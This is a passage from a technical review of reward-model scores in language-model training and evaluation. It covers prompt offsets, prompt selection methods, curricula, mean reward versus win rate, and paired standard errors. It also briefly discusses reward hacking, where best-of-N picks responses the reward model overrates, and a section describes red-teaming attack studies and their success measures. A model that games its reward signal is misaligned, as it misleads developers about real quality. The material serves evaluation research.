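where ε is a fixed margin. If the gap is smaller, their model already does about as well as GPT-4 and has little left to learn from the prompt. This filter dropped about 10 percent of the prompts. They did not test its effect separately from the later steps of their method, in which GPT-4 filtered the response pairs and people labeled them.

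The prompt offset cancels in this difference, but a length bias does not. With a bias of 0.005 points per word, a GPT-4 response that is 100 words longer than the other model's gains half a point, so the prompt looks harder than it is. The filter also drops prompts that both models answer equally badly, although these may be the hardest.

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) samples responses only from the model being trained. Its method, eva, measures how far the best response's reward is above the average or lowest reward for the same prompt, and samples prompts in proportion to that difference. A large difference suggests that the model can answer the prompt well but doesn't do so reliably. A language model then writes variations on the selected prompts. Starting from Gemma-2-9B, with ArmoRM as the scorer, eva raised the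 Arena-Hard win rate from 51.6 to 60.1 percent with DPO, and from 52.6 to 62.4 percent with an online reinforcement learning method. Ye and colleagues found that selecting prompts by the average or variance of their rewards worked less well.

eva therefore prefers the large gaps that RIP rejects. Its starting prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of mostly high-quality prompts, where wide variation is more likely to mean that the model is inconsistent than that the prompt is incoherent. Part of eva's gain may also come from the newly written prompts. Removing the offset makes gaps comparable in one respect, but a developer still has to decide what a large gap means.

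*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Razin and colleagues that links higher reward variance among a model's initial responses to faster reinforcement learning. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the rewards don't indicate which ones to reinforce. But errors in the reward model can also add variance, which would make a prompt with noisy scores look useful.

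A more recent measure estimates how much the model could improve on a prompt without changing very much. Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, define the Exploration Potential Score (EPS) as a weighted average of the rewards minus their ordinary average:

EPS(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ − r̄, with wᵢ = e^(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/β).

The weights approximate how often the optimal model under the standard reinforcement learning objective would give each sampled response. The parameter β sets how strongly that objective penalizes moving away from the starting model. Adding c to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of each weight by e^(c/β), so the weights stay the same. Both averages rise by c, so their difference does not change.

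For the career question with β = 1, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The weighted average is 2.87 and the ordinary average is 2.75, so the score is 0.12. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best response and the score becomes the best reward minus the average, one of the two measures in eva. As β becomes very large, the weights become equal and the score goes to zero.

Yue and colleagues tested EPS on problems that combine text and images, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on different parts of one dataset.

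| Prompts used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 41.90% |
| EPS between 0 and 0.5 | 39.55% |
| EPS of at least 0.5 | 44.85% |
| EPS above 0 | 46.00% |

Prompts with high scores were more useful than those with low positive scores, but using both worked best. EPS can't be negative, because the formula always gives higher rewards higher weights, although Yue and colleagues treat a negative value as possible in a finite sample. Their default rule of keeping prompts with an EPS above 0 therefore removes exactly the prompts whose responses all earned the same reward.

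In the rest of their method, a stronger model with access to the correct answers added hints to the removed prompts, so the overall results do not isolate the effect of selection. They also leave for future work any rewards that a program can't verify. The algebra applies to any reward, but the experiment does not show how a reward model's errors would affect EPS.

### Pass rates and the order of prompts

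When a program checks the answers, the average reward is the pass rate (the fraction of attempts that succeed), which has no prompt offset. The pass rate is still an imperfect measure of difficulty, because random guessing passes a four-option question a quarter of the time but almost never gives the right number when no options are listed.

*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) ranks problems by p(1 − p), the variance of the rewards, where p is the pass rate. The variance peaks at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. It is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, which gives GRPO no learning signal. EPS ranks problems differently because, with a small β, it is close to 1 − p as long as at least one attempt succeeds. For example, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has an EPS of about 0.88 but a p(1 − p) of 0.11.

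A reliable pass rate also requires enough attempts. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, eight attempts would all fail in 92 percent of cases, making the problem look impossible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model up to 256 attempts at each problem, records which attempt first succeeds, and averages the result over three runs. It classifies problems solved on the first attempt as easy and those that take more than 32 attempts as "Frontier" problems.

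These measurements go out of date as the model learns. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that many prompts changed between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000 of training. Their method, HIVE, uses past rewards to narrow down the prompts and then checks how uncertain the current model is about each prompt's text. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, HIVE reached an average accuracy of 59.7 percent using 3.9 million responses. A method that first generates responses and then discards prompts whose responses all receive the same reward reached 57.8 percent with 13.1 million, and a filter applied before training reached 51.6 percent with 6.3 million. RIP and Pre-PPO also score prompts before training, so their scores could become outdated too.

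A developer can use difficulty to order prompts as well as select them. Such an order is called a curriculum, and it usually runs from easy to hard. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, orders its examples by how many correct responses a fixed language model gave. Easy-to-hard order worked better on its validation set than random order, hard-to-easy order or starting with English.

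Other experiments support using prompts of medium difficulty. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), a model trained only on very hard problems earned almost no reward for most of its training, while a curriculum that raised the difficulty as the model improved worked better. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) tried going from harder to easier programming problems, on the theory that starting with easy ones wastes the model's early exploration. Starting with medium problems led to faster and more consistent learning than starting with hard ones. But once training moved to easier problems, performance on medium and hard ones stopped improving and sometimes fell slightly.

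For tasks without an automatic check, *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) orders preference pairs by the difference between the two responses' rewards, starting with the largest. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the prompt offset. A large difference means the two responses are easy to tell apart, but it does not measure how hard the prompt is to answer.

Ordering a mixed collection by raw average reward would sort it partly by topic. If the reward model scored code higher than question answering, as Tencent's did, an easy-to-hard curriculum would begin mostly with code, even if the code problems were no easier. The developer could instead order the prompts within each topic and draw from all topics throughout training. Score differences between topics would then not affect the order, although offsets within a topic could still make some prompts look easier than they are.

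## Mean reward as a measure of a language model

Developers also compare language models by mean reward, the average score of a model's responses over a set of prompts. It takes little compute to calculate, so teams use it to choose between versions of a model during training, and papers often present a higher mean reward as evidence that a new method works.

Suppose models A and B answer the same n prompts, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be their responses to prompt xᵢ. Their mean rewards are

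mean(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, aᵢ) and mean(B) = (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, bᵢ).

Adding a prompt offset c(xᵢ) to the scores raises both means by the average offset, c̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ). The difference between the models stays the same:

[ mean(A) + c̄ ] − [ mean(B) + c̄ ] = mean(A) − mean(B).

The offsets cancel however much they vary from prompt to prompt, but only if the same reward model scores both models and each prompt has the same weight in both averages. If model A fails to finish its answers to 20 long prompts, and the developer drops those prompts from A's average but not from B's, the offsets no longer cancel.

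The mean reward of a single model has no such protection, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out.

### What the offset changes

Suppose model A wrote the career answer that scored 3.1 and the bear story that scored −0.9, and model B wrote the other two responses, which scored 2.4 and 0.4. The table shows several ways to compare the models, first with these scores and then with an offset added to the scores for one of the prompts.

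| | Original scores | Bear story raised by 2 | Career question lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of A | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean reward of B | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| B's lead | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B's lead as a percentage of A's mean | 27% | 14% | 50% |
| A's responses scoring at least 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B's responses scoring at least 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The reward model predicts the same preferences in all three columns. B's mean reward is 0.3 higher than A's in each column, but the share of responses above a fixed score is equal in the first, higher for B in the second, and higher for A in the third.

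A percentage gain in mean reward depends on the scores' offset, even if the offset is the same for every prompt. An increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is a 25 percent gain, but adding 8 points to every score makes it an increase from 10.0 to 10.5, a 5 percent gain. Subtracting 2 points from every score makes the starting value 0 and the percentage undefined. Percentage changes in Celsius temperatures have the same problem, because the zero point is a convention there too. The plain difference is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.5 on a single prompt corresponds to a 62 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response.

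Mean rewards on different prompt sets aren't comparable either. Model B scored 2.4 on the career question and 0.4 on the bear story, but this doesn't show that it is better at career advice than at fiction. We can compare B with A on each prompt, because the prompt's offset cancels when we subtract one score from the other. B trails A by 0.7 on the career question and leads by 1.3 on the bear story.

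### One zero point for all prompts

Some developers shift their scores so that zero marks a baseline. The InstructGPT team set the average score of its contractors' responses to 0, and Dong and colleagues did much the same with their starting model's responses. With InstructGPT's shift, a mean reward of 0.5 on the prompts used to set the zero point means that a model scores half a point above the contractors on average.

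But subtracting the same number from every score doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Suppose the contractors' answers score 3 on career questions and 0 on bear stories, and the prompts are half of each kind. The developer subtracts the average, 1.5, from every score, so the contractors' career answers now score 1.5 and their stories −1.5. A model as good as the contractors on both kinds of prompt has a mean reward of 0 on this mix, but −0.9 on a set with 80 percent stories. Anyone who reads 0 as the contractors' level would conclude that the model had become worse, although only the prompts changed.

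### When the mean and the win rate disagree

A win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's response scores higher than the other's. The offset cancels in both the win rate and the difference in means, but one model can have the higher win rate while the other has the higher mean. In this example, the first four prompts are short factual questions and the last is a request for a story.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
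|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Question 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Question 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Question 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Story | −0.4 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 1.18 | −0.14 |

Model A wins on 80 percent of the prompts, yet B has the higher mean reward. To see why, write A's lead on prompt i as sᵢzᵢ, where sᵢ is the typical spread of scores on that prompt and zᵢ is the lead measured in units of that spread. Then

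mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ zᵢ.

In a mean reward, a prompt whose scores vary five times as widely as another's has five times the weight, whereas a win rate gives every prompt the same weight.

Neither measure is always better. Stories may vary more in quality than answers to factual questions, in which case a large gap deserves more weight. But the reward model may also exaggerate differences between stories, and then a few stories could determine the result of the comparison.

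A compromise is to convert each gap into a predicted preference with the sigmoid function and average the results. A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55 percent chance of winning, and a deficit of 1.5 gives it 18 percent, so the average over the five prompts is 48 percent. This measure accounts for the size of each gap but limits the influence of any one prompt. If the gap on the story doubled to 3, B's lead in mean reward would grow from 0.14 to 0.44, but A's average predicted preference would fall only from 48 to 45 percent.

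Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used win rates to test how well reward models can rank language models. They took 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. They used each reward model to pick a winner in every pair, then ranked the 20 language models and calculated the win rates between them. They compared these results with the rankings and win rates from the human votes. Offsets cannot affect this test, because every comparison is within one prompt.

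For another test, they did need to pool scores across prompts. They took prompts from benchmarks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each, and measured how well the scores separated correct responses from incorrect ones. Before pooling, they rescaled the scores for each prompt so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. This removes each prompt's offset and keeps prompts with a wide spread of scores from dominating.

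### The margin of error

A difference in mean reward can also be due to chance, because another set of prompts, or another sample of responses, would have given a different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two formulas for it. If the models' scores have variances V(A) and V(B), treating the two means as independent gives

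unpaired standard error = √( [ V(A) + V(B) ] / n ).

If both models answered the same prompts, the developer can instead subtract one score from the other on each prompt and measure how much the differences vary:

paired standard error = √( [ V(A) + V(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] / n ).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the same prompts tend to get high scores for both models. The unpaired formula includes this shared variation in the error, even though it cancels in the difference between the means.

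Suppose the scores of both models have variance V and a between-prompt share of p, and each prompt raises or lowers both models' scores by the same amount. The covariance is then pV, and pairing divides the standard error by

1 / √(1 − p).

With a share of 0.5, this factor is about 1.4. (Miller writes in a worked example that pairing reduces the variance by a third when the correlation is 0.5, but the formula gives a half.) If each model's scores on 500 prompts have a standard deviation of 2, and model A leads by 0.2, the unpaired standard error is 0.13 and the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.45. The paired standard error is 0.09, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38. Only the paired interval excludes zero. The unpaired analysis would need 1,000 prompts for the same precision.

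The offset therefore affects the unpaired standard error even though it cancels in the difference. Adding independent offsets with a standard deviation of 4 to the prompts' scores in this example would leave the paired standard error at 0.09 but more than double the unpaired one, to 0.28, which could make a real difference look like noise.

HelpSteer2 gives a rough idea of the benefit in practice. Its responses come from ten different language models, according to Yu and colleagues, so its between-prompt shares approximate the correlation between models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's shares of 0.34 to 0.64 correspond to factors of about 1.2 to 1.7.

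Pairing helps more when each model answers every prompt several times. With four responses per prompt and a share of 0.5, the factor rises from 1.4 to 2.2, because averaging reduces the variation within prompts but not between them. The benefit is smaller if some prompts suit one model better than the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller, especially when repeated answers to a question vary more than the questions do.

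Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Several turns of one conversation, or several wordings of one question, are likely to share an offset and should count as a group. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was 1.34 points when he grouped the questions by passage and 0.44 when he did not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, and cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

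### Average reward in published work

Yu and colleagues, whose RIP method filters training prompts, also used mean reward to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. On HelpSteer2, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average ArmoRM score on a fixed validation set. Every checkpoint answered the same prompts, so the offset doesn't affect this choice.

Their comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training data don't depend on it either. When they sampled 8, 16, 32 or 64 responses to each training prompt, RIP raised the mean score on their held-out prompts by 0.0039, 0.0051, 0.0053 and 0.0067. The last gain is only 3.7 percent of the unfiltered mean of 0.1831, partly because of where ArmoRM's zero happens to be, but the same filtering clearly improved the model's results on AlpacaEval 2.

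Average reward is also commonly used in research on decoding-time alignment, which steers a language model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to transform reward scores before using them to steer two existing methods. ARGS adds a reward to the language model's score for each candidate next word, and controlled decoding (CD) uses a trained predictor of the final reward. The prompts came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 prompts, and the last column gives the share on which it rated the modified method's response at least as high as the original method's.

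| Prompts and language model | Steering method | Mean reward, original | Mean reward, new | Gain | GPT-4 win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | ARGS | 3.23 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | CD | 3.09 | 3.23 | 0.14 | 69.0% |
| SHP, Qwen | ARGS | 3.26 | 3.40 | 0.14 | 75.3% |
| SHP, Qwen | CD | 3.10 | 3.37 | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | ARGS | 1.87 | 2.04 | 0.17 | 59.3% |
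| SHP, Llama | ARGS | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0.32 | 66.7% |

The offset cancels when methods in the same row are compared, so it doesn't affect the conclusion that the new method earns more reward. Comparisons between rows are less safe. Without any steering, Qwen had a mean reward of 2.76 on HH-RLHF and Llama had −0.24, but different reward models scored them, so this doesn't show that Qwen gave better answers. A percentage gain also makes no sense for Llama, because its starting mean is negative. The new method raised that mean from −0.24 to 2.04, which would be calculated as a gain of −950 percent.

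The size of the gain predicts GPT-4's judgments poorly. The smallest and largest gains in the table, 0.10 and 0.32, have the same win-or-tie rate. This may be partly because the two reward models use different units. The win-or-tie rate also has a weakness, because it counts ties in favor of the new method. Two equally good methods that tied on a fifth of the prompts would each get 60 percent, slightly more than the lowest rate in the table.

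*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, AISP, improves on best-of-N sampling by up to about 40 percent. AISP adds random changes to a language model's internal state, scores the resulting responses, and shifts later changes toward those that scored well. Both methods used 1,024 responses per prompt. The 40 percent figure seems to come from Llama 3 on the SHP prompts, where the mean reward was −2.38 with best-of-N and −1.39 with AISP. Adding 3 points to every score would make the improvement 160 percent, and subtracting 10 points would make it 8 percent, although the difference between the methods would still be 0.99.

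The offset does not affect the ranking of the two methods. AISP had a higher mean reward than ordinary best-of-N in all twelve combinations of prompts, language model and reward model. GPT-4, which compared 100 pairs of responses in each of three trials, preferred AISP more often in nine combinations, was evenly split in two, and preferred best-of-N in one. In that one, with Vicuna-7B and the reward model Eurus on HH-RLHF, AISP's mean reward was slightly higher (−3.65 against −3.71), but AISP won 32.3 percent of comparisons and lost 33.0 percent. Even the clearer results are uncertain. With Llama 3, AISP raised the mean reward by 0.99, won 51.3 percent of comparisons and lost 42.0 percent. That margin of 9.3 points has a standard error of about 5.5 if all 300 judgments were independent.

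Reward hacking is a separate reason to distrust mean reward. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) raised the number of responses in best-of-N sampling from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Mean reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. The prompts and the reward model stayed the same, so the offset can't explain the divergence. With more responses to choose from, best-of-N was more likely to pick one that the reward model overrated relative to other answers to the same prompt. Removing the offset would not correct this ranking error. Detecting it requires a measure from outside the reward model, such as accuracy or human preference.

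### Counting responses above a fixed score

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, reports the share of answers that met a fixed reward model cutoff. Pant trained OPT-350M, a small language model, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, or one after the other. Each version answered the same 50 harmful prompts, each containing the word "kill," "murder" or "rape," and 50 ordinary prompts. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the answers. Pant counted an answer to a harmful prompt as harmless if it scored at least −3, and an answer to an ordinary prompt as helpful if it scored above −2. Pant chose both cutoffs by inspecting samples.

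| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Reported change in harmless share | Reported change in helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 22% | | |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | +14.29% | +154.55% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −14.29% | +109.09% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | +4.76% | +200.00% |

All of these figures depend on the offset. If the reward model scored every answer to a violent prompt one point lower, all four harmless shares could fall, and by different amounts. The percentages also make small differences look larger, since the increase of 4.76 percent is one extra response out of 50. The improvement in helpfulness, from 11 responses to 33, is large enough that a moderate shift in the scores probably wouldn't reverse it.

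The study also illustrates how a cutoff can change a ranking. DPO lowered the original model's share of harmless responses but raised its mean reward on the harmful prompts, which had been the lowest of the four models. The original model's scores also varied most, and a few very low ones could explain the disagreement. Only the comparison of means is independent of the offset, but with 50 prompts neither result is strong evidence.

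### Harmfulness scores in red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Whether an attack succeeded is a question about a single response, but in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) measured success with a model trained on comparisons between two. At Anthropic, they had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks in conversations with language models of different sizes and types. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, another name for a reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

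Ganguli and colleagues compared the language models by averaging the lowest score from each conversation. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the preference model scores each reply in the context of everything before it. The conversation so far therefore serves as the prompt, and its offset can differ between topics and between turns.

The offset doesn't cancel exactly in this comparison, because the workers wrote their own attacks, so the models answered different prompts. Randomly assigning workers to models reduces the problem, since each model should get a similar mix of topics. But about 50 workers made some 80 percent of the attacks, so the assignment evens out differences less well than if each attack came from a different worker. Later prompts also depend on the model's earlier replies. A worker may keep trying after a refusal, and a longer conversation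 is more likely to contain a very low score.

Random assignment can't fix another weakness in the comparison. One type of model returned the least harmful of 16 replies according to the preference model, and another was trained to earn high scores from it, so both had an advantage on a measure based on the same scores. Ganguli and colleagues found the first type the hardest to attack, but note that it tended to be harmless by being evasive. They also had the workers rate the success of each attack from 0 to 4, and these ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the preference model's offset.

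Replacing the preference model with a classifier or a judge that uses a fixed scale removes the free constant, but the result can still be wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several such evaluators. One judge grades harm from 1 to 5 and counts the attack as successful at 3 or more. Another gives five safety scores from 0 to 10 and counts the attack as successful when their average is below 5. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 3 of 1,040 responses to one automated attack, and none of the 48 labeled successful. It detects toxic language, but most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in neutral wording.

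### What to report

A comparison of two models by reward should use the same prompts for both and report the difference between their mean rewards as well as each mean. Miller recommends adding the paired standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. Wins, ties and losses should appear separately, so that readers can see whether a few prompts with large gaps account for the difference.

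Results by category can show differences that an overall average hides. In this invented example, models A and B answered 300 factual questions and 100 requests for stories.

| Category | Prompts | A's lead in mean reward | Paired standard error | A wins | Ties | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 300 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 56% | 4% | 40% |
| Stories | 100 | −0.50 | 0.15 | 38% | 2% | 60% |
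| All | 400 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 51.5% | 3.5% | 45% |

Overall, the two models are hard to tell apart, and the mean and the win rate rank them in opposite orders. By category, this reward model scores A higher on factual questions and B higher on stories. The better choice depends on what users will ask, and a developer who expects a different mix of prompts can reweight the categories.

The report should also give the average length of each model's responses, because a length bias does not cancel and could account for B's entire lead on stories. Readers also need to know whether either model was trained or steered with the reward model that scored it. If so, people or a different scorer need to compare the models to rule out reward hacking.

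## Testing whether a scorer can compare responses across prompts

Developers will probably look up a reward model's benchmark results before using it to filter data. RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, measures the share of prompts on which the model scores the better of two responses higher. RM-Bench and JudgeBench work the same way. Prompt offsets cancel when both responses answer the same prompt, so a reward model could choose correctly on all of RewardBench and still be useless for pooled selection.

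Using more responses per prompt doesn't help. In a test with 32 responses to each prompt, Frick and colleagues also measured the quality of the response that the reward model scored highest. They discarded prompts on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because no choice could be better than another. They also dropped most prompts with fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent correct responses. These exclusions make sense for testing best-of-N selection, but a filter should keep nearly all the responses to some of those prompts and almost none to others. The benchmark therefore omits the prompts on which comparisons across prompts matter most.

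### When pooled agreement hides weak ranking

Another test is to score responses to many prompts and calculate one correlation between the scores and quality labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a scorer can do well on this test and still be bad at choosing between responses to the same prompt.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each, all from Llama models. Three came from a 70-billion-parameter model, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared the grades with quality labels between 0 and 1 that came with the data. Landesberg takes these labels as given and doesn't explain how they were produced.

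The pooled correlation between grades and labels was 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's mean from both, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses on 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Landesberg also reports recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best response − quality of random choice).

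If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, choosing one at random gives an average quality of about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same grade does no better, so its recovery is 0. GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0 percent.

The gap between the two correlations arises because most of the variation is between prompts. The between-prompt share was 74 percent for GPT-5's grades and 81 percent for the labels. With S for the grades, O for the labels and p for a between-prompt share, the covariance of grades and labels is the covariance of their prompt means plus the covariance of their deviations from those means. Dividing by the overall standard deviations gives

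r_pooled = r_between · √(p_S · p_O) + r_within · √((1 − p_S)(1 − p_O)).

Landesberg's figures give a correlation between prompt means of about 0.53:

0.47 ≈ 0.53 · 0.77 + 0.27 · 0.22 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06.

About 87 percent of the pooled correlation therefore comes from agreement about prompts. If GPT-5 had ranked the responses to each prompt at random, the pooled correlation would still have been 0.41. Perfect agreement within prompts would have raised it only to 0.63.

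Agreement about prompts is useless for best-of-N, but it may be the judge's most useful feature for filtering, since it could help a developer drop prompts on which all the responses are poor. The agreement could also come from a shared preference for certain topics or long answers, and we can't tell how much of it reflects quality without knowing who or what produced the labels.

### Ties and pairwise judging

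GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave equal grades to 67 percent of pairs of responses to the same prompt, whereas only 16 percent of pairs had equal labels. On 99 percent of prompts, at least two responses shared the top grade, so the final choice was partly random. When two grades differed, their order matched the labels' order 67.6 percent of the time.

The main problem is probably that GPT-5 gave similar responses the same few grades, not that it had too few grades available. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent. Averaging five grades per response in a 500-prompt test reduced ties for first place from 99 to 29 percent but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

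Rescaling the grades doesn't help either. Landesberg fitted functions that convert judges' grades into predicted labels without ever reversing their order. Across five judges, this raised the pooled correlation by about 23 percent on average but left recovery almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would think the judges had become better at choosing responses.

Having GPT-5 compare two responses directly, instead of grading them separately, cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raised both recovery figures. But when the separate grades tied and the labels did not, GPT-5's direct comparison was correct 78.5 percent of the time.

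The advantage disappeared when Landesberg chose the best of four responses by comparing all six possible pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was 12.3 percent from comparisons and 26.2 percent from separate grades. With GPT-5, it was 68.6 and 79.8 percent. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively, and GPT-5's results are so far above its 21.0 percent in the main test that they are weak evidence of the usual level of recovery. But they show that a developer can't assume pairwise judging will help. Pairwise judging also can't replace scores in a filter, which has to compare responses to different prompts.

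Reward models usually return finely graded numbers, so ties should matter much less for them than for LLM judges. The split of the pooled correlation applies to both.

### Other judges and other responses

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
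| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does. The within-prompt correlation ranks GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude has the higher recovery. A pooled correlation can therefore be reasonable for choosing among judges on one dataset, even though it exaggerates how well they select responses. GPT-5.2's figures may be high because it is much more accurate or because a similar model produced the labels.

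The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations also depends on the prompts. Landesberg ran the test on 512 mathematics prompts from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where only 30 percent of the variance in correctness lay between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. The between-prompt share was low partly because Frick and colleagues had removed prompts whose responses were nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect.

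The choice of responses also affects the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each of the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart. Within-prompt measures can also look too good if the test includes bad responses that the developer's own model would rarely write.

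Best-of-N usually draws all its responses from one model, which makes them more alike. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg took four responses from Llama-3.3-70B and used GPT-5.2's grades as the labels. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.70 with those grades but a recovery of only 2.2 percent. The gap is large, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

### Comparing satisfied and unsatisfied users

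Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tested directly whether scores are comparable across prompts. They trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 responses from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b to infer each user's satisfaction with a response from the user's next message. Satisfaction has four ordered levels, and WildReward was trained to estimate the probability that it exceeds each of the lowest three. The score is 1 plus the sum of those three probabilities.

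Peng and colleagues ran the test on 948 conversations from outside the training data, each with one response labeled satisfying or unsatisfying. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen satisfying response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsatisfying one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The two responses almost always belong to different conversations, so their prompt offsets don't cancel.

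Suppose users liked the career answer that scored 3.1 and the bear story that scored 0.4, and disliked the other two responses, which scored 2.4 and −0.9. There are four ways to pair a liked response with a disliked one, and the liked response scores higher in three of them.

| | Original scores | Bear story raised by 2.5 | Bear story raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices within a prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
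| Pooled ROC-AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Two of the four comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so they are correct regardless of the offsets and keep the ROC-AUC from falling below 0.75. With 500 prompts, only 1 in 500 comparisons would be within a prompt, so large random offsets would lower the ROC-AUC to about 0.5 even if the reward model ranked every pair of responses to the same prompt correctly.

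A developer can't tell from the name ROC-AUC alone whether offsets affect the result. Frick and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, but they calculated it from their rescaled scores, so offsets can't affect it.

WildReward had a clearly higher pooled ROC-AUC than the conventional reward models in the test, which were trained on preference pairs. Peng and colleagues attribute this advantage to training on one scale for all conversations. On RewardBench, however, WildReward's 8-billion-parameter version scores 86.0 percent, lower than seven of the eight conventional models the paper lists.

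That explanation is plausible, but the test favors WildReward. The test labels came from the same process as WildReward's training labels, so WildReward could also have learned gpt-oss-120b's labeling habits. When a user's message was unclear, the labeling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to make its own judgment of the response, so some labels may not reflect the user's opinion. Two of the researchers checked the negative labels and removed cases where they thought the complaint reflected personal preference. This makes the labels cleaner but not independent of the training process.

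User satisfaction also differs from quality. People who ask for code may report errors more often than people who ask for stories because errors in code are easier to notice. A model that learned this pattern could raise its ROC-AUC by recognizing the kind of prompt, without judging the response. Peng and colleagues could have measured this effect by testing a predictor that receives only the prompt.

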